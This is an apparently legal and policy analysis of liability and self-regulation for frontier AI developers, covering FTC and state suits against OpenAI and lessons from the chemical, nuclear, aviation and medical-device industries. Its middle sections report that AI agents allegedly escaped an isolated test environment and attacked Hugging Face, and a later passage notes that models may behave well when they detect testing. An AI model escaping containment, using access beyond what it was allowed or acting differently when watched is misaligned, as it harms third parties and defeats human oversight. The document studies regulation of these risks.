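| "We aim to have safeguards ready before release" | Aim | The company had no such aim or made no real effort |
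| "Our safeguards will keep the risk low" | Prediction | The company had no reasonable basis for the prediction |

A protocol's claims must also reach consumers. Few chatbot users have read the developer's capability thresholds, so a false claim in a technical document may mislead very few of them. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company repeated the claim in an advertisement, on a product page or in a sales pitch to business customers.

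Materiality is easier to show, because the FTC presumes that safety claims are material. A company might reply that nobody chooses a chatbot for how well its model weights are protected from theft, but a hospital or bank choosing a supplier might well care about that.

The larger difficulty is that the people most at risk may never have relied on the promise. Hugging Face would have been just as exposed to OpenAI's agents if nobody there had read about OpenAI's safeguards. Deception law can punish a company for making a false statement about its safeguards, but it does not require the company to have any.

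The FTC's power over unfair practices partly fills that gap. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could use this power against a hotel group's weak data security. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that had promised nothing, if the FTC could show a likely injury to consumers.

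The FTC, however, generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can obtain an order that forbids the conduct, often for 20 years, and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. A developer that breaks a safety promise for the first time might therefore face little more than legal fees and embarrassment, but the order would make its next promise on the subject binding.

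### Federal and state investigations

The FTC has begun to look at whether AI companies broke these rules. In summer 2026 it opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers, and it confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic.

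Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to seek testimony from the companies' top executives. Those documents would suit a deception case because investigators could compare each company's statements to customers with its own records. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

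The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which, according to Engadget, was more concerned with American industry's lead than with regulation. He may therefore face some pressure to be lenient with the companies, though the subpoenas suggest he has not been so far.

States have their own versions of the federal ban, and several acted faster. On 4 August, state attorneys general told OpenAI in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that its "inability or unwillingness" to ensure safety posed an imminent risk to their states. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that month under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

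On 14 October eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis 2026). According to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026), the allegations include that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The suits fit the deception test well, though they have little to do with capability thresholds. ChatGPT is a consumer product, so claims that it is safe reach the same users who may be harmed.

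### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit was the first by a state specifically over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. It concerns how the company tests models before release, which is much closer to what a safety protocol covers.

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left a test environment that should have been isolated, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days and allegedly involved some 700 agents. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

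In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta contrasts these events with OpenAI's assurances. He alleges that the company told the public it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to keep models from breaking out. He claims that OpenAI instead removed protections from its experimental models, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies.

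As Bonta describes them, most of these assurances are claims of present fact. A court can check "we monitor our tests" against the monitoring logs far more easily than it can decide whether a remaining risk was acceptable. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

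California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. In a statement, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor, but even minor escapes would matter to the deception claim if OpenAI was telling the public at the time that its test environments were secure.

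### The two claims

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under the law if it is likely to deceive the public, and the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone relied on it. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about its testing. It also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission, an allegation that does not depend on anything OpenAI promised.

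The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a government stop conduct that harms or threatens a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. This claim also does not require a broken promise, so a developer with a weak protocol, or none, could face the same suit.

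Courts disagree about how far nuisance law reaches. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew of the danger. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply the doctrine to the sale of opioids, partly because it did not want to make manufacturers responsible for lawful products they no longer controlled. That objection does not apply to California's case against OpenAI, because the company was running the tests itself. But much of the harm the state describes, such as attacks on power grids and hospitals, has not happened, and OpenAI can argue that a break-in at one company did not affect a considerable number of people.

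### Why California used older law

The complaint's title page lists two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one under the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, and does not cite SB 53. The state could still argue that OpenAI's unlawful practices included a breach of SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on violations of other statutes.

The state gives a reason of principle in its complaint, arguing that although the technology may be new, state laws against harming the public and deceiving consumers are not. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the passage at length. There are also practical reasons, which the state has not had to spell out.

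Under SB 53, California would have had to show that OpenAI broke the framework it had designated for that law or misled people about catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue at length about one ambiguous sentence, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had shown. The break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The older consumer-protection law also covers misleading statements about ordinary security.

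SB 53 also offers only fines. Under the older laws California can ask a judge to change how OpenAI works.

When Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he also signed a binding agreement with the company that contained security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Officials can enforce such an agreement without showing that consumers were misled. Breach of the agreement is not one of the two claims, but the agreement may help the state argue that OpenAI understood what was expected.

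### What the state wants from OpenAI

California wants an order that would require OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If the state gets the order, a judge will have set minimum safeguards that OpenAI did not choose. SB 53 gives no official that power. But the order would bind only OpenAI, and few judges know how to design an isolated test environment for AI agents, so the court would have to rely heavily on experts, including OpenAI's own.

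The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair practices, give up the resulting profits and pay civil penalties. In its complaint, the state seeks penalties and equitable relief, although NPR describes the money as damages, which compensate a person for a loss.

The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together (80 × $2,500 × 2), a small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each time a misleading statement reached someone, a million violations would cost each defendant up to $2.5 billion.

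A total on that second scale is unlikely but not absurd. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. That marketing went directly to doctors and patients, and California would have to show that OpenAI's statements about its laboratory reached the public in a comparable way.

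The suit could be useful even if the state wins little money. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026), Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Outsiders have rarely been able to tell whether a developer followed its own protocol, and a court can compel the developer to hand over documents that would show whether it did. Myrow points out that the fuller account may not emerge if the parties settle before trial.

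### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that all the leading laboratories had found the same problem and that California seemed to be targeting only one, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. OpenAI also denied obstructing the investigation. It said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face.

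California disputes this account and says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A judge can resolve the dispute by looking at what the company handed over.

The improvements since July may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary, but they do less to answer the claim that earlier statements were false. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI has promised "more isolated" test environments and faster intervention when agents misbehave. The state's lawyers will probably ask why the old environments were not isolated enough, given what the company had said about them.

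No court has ruled on any of this. California's allegations remain untested, as do those of the eight states.

### Negligence and the customs of an industry

Pusateri appeals to normal industry practice by pointing to other laboratories. Litigants have long made that argument in negligence cases, but it has limited force.

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the caution a reasonable party would have used in the circumstances), and thereby caused them harm. Florida included negligence in its suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, alongside deceptive practices, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

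To judge whether a firm was negligent, courts often look first at what comparable firms do. If every other frontier developer keeps its test models off the internet, one that does not will have trouble defending that choice. A competitor's stricter protocol can also show that a safeguard was practical and affordable. But industry custom is not decisive, as the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper* established in 1932.

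Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecasts that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied them at the time, so the owner could say that it had followed common practice. Judge Learned Hand still held it liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices, and that the courts decide what prudence requires.

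In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand explained how a court might decide. Let *B* be the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

If better monitoring of test agents cost $2 million and prevented a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, it would avoid an expected loss of $5 million (0.01 × $500 million), so a reasonable company would pay for it even if none of its rivals did. Real cases are usually harder because nobody has a reliable figure for the probability that a test agent will escape and cause serious damage, and the two sides' experts could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

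A company's own rules count as evidence in the same limited way. If OpenAI's protocol required a safeguard and the company skipped it, an injured person could argue that OpenAI thought the safeguard necessary. But courts generally do not treat the rule as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who had slipped on a wet floor relied on the store's employee manual. Indiana's Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have told the jury to treat the manual as a measure of ordinary care, because a firm may set itself a higher standard than the law does. Punishing firms for doing so would discourage them from writing careful rules.

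A developer can follow its own safety protocol perfectly and still be negligent if the protocol is weak and a reasonable developer would have done more.

Under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, someone who volunteers to protect others may be liable if they do it carelessly and people are hurt because they relied on the protection. If a developer told hospitals that it would warn them before a model able to attack their systems became available, and the hospitals delayed their own defences as a result, the developer could be liable for failing to warn them. A general statement in a protocol that the company takes security seriously would probably not create this liability.

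Companies' warnings can also count against them, because harm is easier to call foreseeable if the defendant predicted it. California stresses that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Four days before Bonta filed his suit, four nonprofit groups went further and asked a San Francisco court for an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes statements about catastrophe by the companies' leaders as evidence of what they knew. Unlike Bonta, private parties can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation may meet this requirement if it had to divert resources to respond to the conduct.

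In a November 2026 securities filing that the nonprofits quote, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This points to a general limit of liability law, which is that a company cannot pay more than it owns and can insure. If an accident might cost $1 trillion and a developer could pay at most $100 billion, the threat of damages reflects only a tenth of the harm. Negligence law may deter break-ins at other companies fairly well, but it is a poor substitute for prevention when the possible harm is that large.

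### Legal credit for following a recognised framework

Nobody can be sure what a court will consider reasonable, so some states give companies credit for following a recognised risk framework. This is usually the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The framework is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing an AI system's risks.

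Texas gives such credit in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. The act bans a short list of uses, such as developing a system intended to encourage people to harm themselves or others. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through adversarial testing. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation.

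Colorado's legislature included a broader version in its 2024 AI Act, but postponed the act before it took effect. As passed, the act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. A company that met the act's detailed requirements would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. A company would also have a defence if it found and corrected a violation while complying with NIST's framework or an equivalent.

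Neither law would help a frontier developer much in a case like California's, because Texas's defence applies to violations of the Texas act and the Colorado provisions concern discrimination. A company's own protocol would also hardly count as nationally recognised, though a developer might try to argue that the European Union's Code of Practice does.

The idea could still be extended to severe risks. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies a defence in data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard. Such a defence could reward good procedure whether or not it works. NIST's framework describes how to manage risk but does not specify how dangerous a model may be or which safeguards a dangerous one needs. California's SB 813 is more cautious because it lets courts consider a recognised audit without treating it as conclusive.

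### The incentive to promise less

Companies have a reason not to make promises they can be sued for breaking. SB 53 creates this incentive for the safety frameworks it requires, and consumer law extends it to advertisements, blog posts and interviews.

A company choosing between a precise promise and a vague one will weigh what the precise one is worth against the added legal risk. Let *v* be the extra value of the precise promise, for example in sales to cautious customers. Let *p* be the chance of losing a case over it, *q* the smaller chance of losing over the vague version, and *L* the cost of losing. A company that cares only about money will choose the vague promise if

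(p − q) × L > v.

Suppose a precise safety promise is worth $10 million to a company, but the company has a 15% chance of losing a case over it, compared with 2% if the wording is vague. If losing would cost $100 million, the precise wording adds $13 million in expected liability, so the company will choose the vague wording. If losing would cost $50 million, it adds only $6.5 million, and the company will keep the precise promise. The two options break even at about $77 million, and penalties above that seem to produce vaguer protocols.

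This assumes that the penalty does not affect the company's behaviour, but a company facing a larger penalty may try harder to keep its word. If better compliance reduced *p* from 15% to 5%, a $100 million loss would add only $3 million to the cost of being precise, and the company would keep the precise promise unless the improvement cost more than $7 million. Liability should therefore least discourage promises that a company can keep cheaply, such as running a monitor during every test, and most discourage promises about results that nobody can guarantee, such as keeping a model from ever escaping. Losing some of the latter may do little harm, since a company should probably not promise a result it cannot guarantee.

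The effect on warnings is more troubling. If lawyers can quote a frank statement about danger as proof that harm was foreseeable, a company may tell its staff to write less down and its executives to say less in public. California already accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. The public record does not yet show companies generally saying less about danger. Mint reports that on 16 September, after Bonta had opened his investigation, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents in which it promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". OpenAI may have judged that seeming secretive would do it more harm than disclosure, or simply thought disclosure was right.

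Legislators can also make some of the content compulsory, so that a company cannot protect itself by leaving out a required subject. SB 53 specifies which subjects a company must cover, but not how strong its promises must be. The European Code goes further by requiring measurable risk tiers and setting standards for tests. The more of the content the law fixes, the less a company can gain from careful wording, although officials then have to keep the requirements up to date.

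Courts can also limit what a company gains from being vague. In a deception case, they consider how a reasonable reader would understand the whole statement, so a company that says it tests models "under appropriate controls" may still mislead people if it has hardly any controls. A company can deceive by omission if it describes its safeguards in detail but leaves out that it switches them off during testing.

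Careful wording is no defence to negligence or public nuisance, because neither depends on what the company promised. A developer that removed every commitment from its protocol would still have to take reasonable care, and an injured person could cite competitors' protocols to show what that involved. The developer would also lose evidence in its own favour, since proof that it had followed a detailed and sensible protocol would help its defence. A strong duty of care therefore usefully complements the law on deception, as long as courts, like Indiana's, do not punish a company merely for setting itself a higher standard than the law requires.

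## What other industries show about regulating through internal procedures

No court has yet judged a frontier developer's safety protocol, but governments have for decades told firms in other industries to plan and run their own risk controls. The best data are on toxic chemicals, because large American plants must report their releases each year. There is less data on nuclear power, aviation and medical software, but their histories show in more detail how such arrangements succeed or fail.

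### Compulsory planning and toxic pollution

During the 1990s, fourteen US states required manufacturing plants to write plans for preventing toxic pollution and report publicly on their progress. The plants chose their own goals and methods, much as AI developers do under California's SB 53.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tested management-based regulation by comparing just over 31,000 plants in states with and without these laws, using the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of reported releases. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller), the final report of the project that included Bennear's study, states that plants required to plan cut their releases by 30% more than other plants. They were also more likely to change their production to create less pollution in the first place.

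States chose whether to pass these laws, so greener states might have had cleaner plants anyway. The study controlled for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations and differences between plants, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The register may also overstate the improvement, because a plant stops reporting a chemical once it uses less than a threshold amount. Suppose a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals. The next year it releases 495 pounds of the first, and its use of the second falls just below the threshold. Its reported total drops from 1,000 pounds to 495, although the true figure may be 995. Stavins and Miller found that this effect might account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts, where plants had to report their use of chemicals as well as their releases. Compute thresholds for AI models could distort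 the record in a similar way.

Stavins and Miller argue that a law requiring only a plan can still reduce pollution because planning leads managers to find improvements worth making. Plants that can cut pollution cheaply do so, while those that would have to spend heavily carry on as before. If AI developers respond in the same way, a planning law should lead them to adopt inexpensive safeguards, such as better records of who accesses the model weights, but it probably won't persuade them to delay a profitable release.

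Disclosure alone may do even less. The same project found no evidence that having to disclose their releases led chlorine manufacturers to adopt cleaner technology.

### Responsible Care and its missing penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association created a voluntary programme, Responsible Care, in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The pollution code called for continuing reductions without saying how large, so a company could have met that requirement by using less paper in its offices.

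*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. It followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members of the program were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than was typical for their sector.

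Membership did not make firms improve faster. After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. In a second comparison, relative to their sector, members improved more slowly by about a tenth of a standard deviation a year. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, but few firms joined or left during the study, so this test relied on few cases. The evidence that the programme did not speed up members' improvement is fairly strong, but the evidence that it slowed their improvement is much weaker.

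Responsible Care may have done better than the figures suggest. Its members may have reported their releases more honestly than other firms, and the figures omit parts of the codes, such as preparation for accidents. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the programme may have contributed by drawing attention to firms outside it.

King and Lenox attribute the disappointing result to the lack of penalties. The association had never expelled a member for poor performance, and nobody outside a company had to verify its self-assessment. A shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because a careless firm that adopts it looks much like a careful one. The White House accord creates the same risk, because its signatories all promise the same controls and don't have to publish their audits.

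By 2002 the industry had responded by replacing its old codes and introducing a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Andrew King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. Outsiders could do that research only because federal law already required the plants to publish their emissions, whereas frontier AI developers publish nothing comparable.

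### When firms follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn which ones kept their commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

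The results about surveillance and threats are compatible because they concern different moments. A firm that makes a promise to escape a penalty gets what it wanted as soon as it promises. Regular inspections give it a reason to keep the promise and reassure it that competitors are not saving money by cheating.

Frontier AI has had roughly the opposite combination. Six companies signed the White House accord after a summer of security failures, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several of them. No official routinely inspects their laboratories. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody is known to have threatened a company with a specific penalty for refusing to sign. But if the finding carries over, officials would gain more from checking on the signatories than from collecting more signatures. The past conduct of Meta and xAI is also a warning sign, because they had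 failed to keep their Seoul promise in full before they signed the accord.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is probably the most admired example of industry self-regulation. US utilities founded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when a presidential commission concluded that meeting federal rules was not enough. INPO sets performance objectives above the legal minimum, and the utilities decide how to meet them. It sends teams to evaluate each plant about once every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress.

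INPO can't fine a utility or close a plant. It relies on peer pressure, and chief executives must attend the meeting where they discuss their plants' evaluations. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, who then chaired a large power company, as saying he always knew what was going on at its nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired units. The executives have good reason to care about one another's plants, because a serious accident at one could turn the public and the government against all of them. An insurer that the utilities sponsor also receives the evaluations.

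The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has extensive information of its own. It licenses every plant, normally stations two inspectors at each, and can impose fines. Under the rules that GAO described, its resident inspectors had to read INPO's reports but could not take copies or base enforcement on them. This kept the NRC from relying on the industry's account. INPO wanted its reports kept private so that plant staff would speak frankly.

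That frankness left the public less informed. Over two years, the NRC decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities in private. One of these warnings concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless.

King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful at reducing accident risk. Rees also noted that INPO had few members, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stood behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO's share of the credit is hard to determine because the government also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island.

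At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the NRC learned how little an inspection of management procedures can reveal. In 1979 the agency had recommended an additional pump for the system that supplies water to the plant's steam generators, but gave the owner time to consider alternatives. NRC inspectors examined the plant's management controls in 1984. The owner had still not installed the pump when a series of equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the whole system. NRC staff told GAO that inspections focused on management controls had not detected the potential for such extensive failures. The agency then began to examine individual safety systems in depth, from design through testing, and to look for a management cause only after finding a fault in the equipment.

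An AI auditor could work in the same order, first testing whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model and, if the monitor fails, asking why the company's procedures missed the problem. California's SB 813 instead starts with the company's internal controls.

The arrangement may soon face a new test. According to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has...* (Nilsen, 2026), the NRC was proposing in March 2026 to cut its annual inspection hours by 40%, though not the work of its resident inspectors. One NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants had missed. Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the agency, pointed to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, where the operator's "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems. If American plants stay safe with far less federal inspection, the case for self-regulation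 will look stronger, but finding out could take many years.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees checked designs against federal rules on the agency's behalf, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general (2020), the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

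The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. Late in development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the control surface on the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not make the change clear to the FAA engineers responsible for the safety review. Boeing also got the agency to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

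Some people inside Boeing had seen the danger. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the crashes (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, a delay he considered potentially catastrophic. At least four of the employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the result, and none reported it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents from this group said they had felt undue pressure.

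The FAA could have refused to certify the plane, a power no American official has over a frontier model. That power was of little use while Boeing controlled what the agency knew. The late change to MCAS is particularly relevant to AI because a developer can give a model more tools or autonomy after the main safety tests, and a regulator that sees only the original assessment will then be judging a system that has since changed.

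Congress kept delegation but tightened it in 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, companies may not interfere with their work, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The FAA still relies on these employees because it can't do all the engineering itself, but the reform is meant to make them answer to the agency rather than to their employer.

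### The FDA's attempt to approve companies instead of products

Between 2017 and 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested whether it could assess a company's culture and procedures once and then review its software products more lightly. The agency tried this because software changes much faster than other medical devices. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes what it learned.

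Nine companies took part. They kept control of how they developed and tested their software, and voluntarily gave the FDA extra information. Officials visited them, interviewed their specialists and collected about 250 performance indicators on matters such as complaints, defects, security and withdrawn updates. The FDA learned more from these indicators than from written procedures. It could distinguish a company that only followed its procedures from one that changed a product because its data had revealed a problem. Assessments of AI safety protocols still look mostly at the text of the protocols, and would improve if they made the same distinction.

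The FDA tested whether an appraisal could replace part of the normal review by building mock applications from the new material and comparing them with conventional ones. Reviewers could use either a simple statement that a company had passed or a detailed report. A summary between the two was the least useful and raised more questions than it answered. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support a decision on a product.

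The main finding was that a good company can still make a device that does not work. The FDA concluded that, for moderate-risk devices in general, appraising the company could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews of the device. It considered product reviews particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk products, it had not yet determined when an appraisal alone would be enough.

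The pilot also exposed a legal problem. The FDA could not make participants hand over more than existing law required, and it concluded that the full programme would need a new statute. At least one expert had warned the agency of this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. But the normal review process stayed in place throughout, so patients did not depend on an untested system. The United States has no such process for frontier AI.

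### The conditions that mattered

Scholars who favour management-based regulation for AI do not expect companies to supervise themselves. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules. They compare the flexible alternative to a dog's leash, which protects passers-by only while someone keeps hold of it. The older industries differed a good deal in who held the leash and what that person could see:

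| Arrangement | Could outsiders measure the harm? | Who could punish a weak performer? | Did one firm's failure hurt the others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pollution planning | Yes, from yearly release figures | State officials, for failing to plan or report | Little |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Yes, from the same figures | The trade association, which expelled nobody | Yes, through public opinion |
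| INPO | Partly, from faults that plants must report | The NRC | Yes, an accident could threaten the whole industry |
| 737 MAX certification | Only after the crashes | The FAA | Little, and a rival could gain |
| The FDA's pilot | Partly, from complaints and defects | The FDA, through its normal review | Little |

Responsible Care had measurable results and a shared reputation to protect, but these were not enough without penalties. The FAA had ample power but lacked information. INPO came closest to having all of these, in an industry with few firms and limited competition.

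### Measuring safety when disasters are rare

Stavins and Miller's model supports Coglianese and Lazer's view that management-based regulation suits cases where firms vary and risks are hard to measure, which describes frontier AI well. But Stavins and Miller also assume that better planning reduces risk, and Bennear could confirm this for toxic chemicals only because the pollution was measurable. Nobody has shown that better planning reduces catastrophic AI risks.

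The record of disasters can't soon show whether AI developers' protocols work. Suppose five leading developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of seeing none in three years is about 86% (0.99^15 ≈ 0.86), so a clean record would be very weak evidence that their protocols work. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% a year, observers would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years with five developers.

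Nuclear regulators have the same difficulty with meltdowns, and they address it partly by collecting reports of lesser faults. AI developers could similarly report, for example, every escape from a test environment, every monitor failure and every time a model used access it should not have had. The 80 losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI would be useful data if every developer counted such incidents in the same way. Yet small failures may not predict large ones. Unlike a valve, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave well for that reason.

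Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that frontier models are harder to assess than drugs. Drug regulators know what product they are approving and can estimate its harms through trials. A frontier model is a less clearly defined product because other companies adapt it and build on it, and experts may not be able to list its possible harms in advance, let alone estimate their probabilities.

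### Regulators in reserve and rivals with something to gain

The European Union's AI Office comes closest to the NRC's role, although it has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. In the United States, California can sue developers but can't inspect them, and CAISI can test models but can't punish anyone. An American version of INPO for AI would therefore have much weaker regulators behind it than INPO has in the NRC.

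AI developers are harmed by one another's failures, but not equally. The break-in at Hugging Face damaged trust in all the leading developers and helped bring federal and state investigators to several of them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each firm a reason to leave the effort to others. AI companies also compete for the same customers far more directly than nuclear utilities did, so a developer may benefit overall from a rival's scandal even if it loses some public trust.

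Competition also makes INPO's private peer review hard to copy. Utilities in different regions could show one another their weaknesses at little commercial cost. An AI developer that let a rival's engineers inspect its training methods might lose its lead, and the contact would raise antitrust concerns about what else the companies discussed. Permanent inspectors who were bound to secrecy and worked for none of the companies could avoid much of this risk.

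### Finding inspectors and keeping up

Both the FAA and the NRC needed people who could question a company's engineers on equal terms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, compares auditing in nine other industries to work out who should audit advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, and that private auditors handle more routine checks of governance and security under public supervision. It estimates that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for this, but CAISI's small budget would not pay for many of them.

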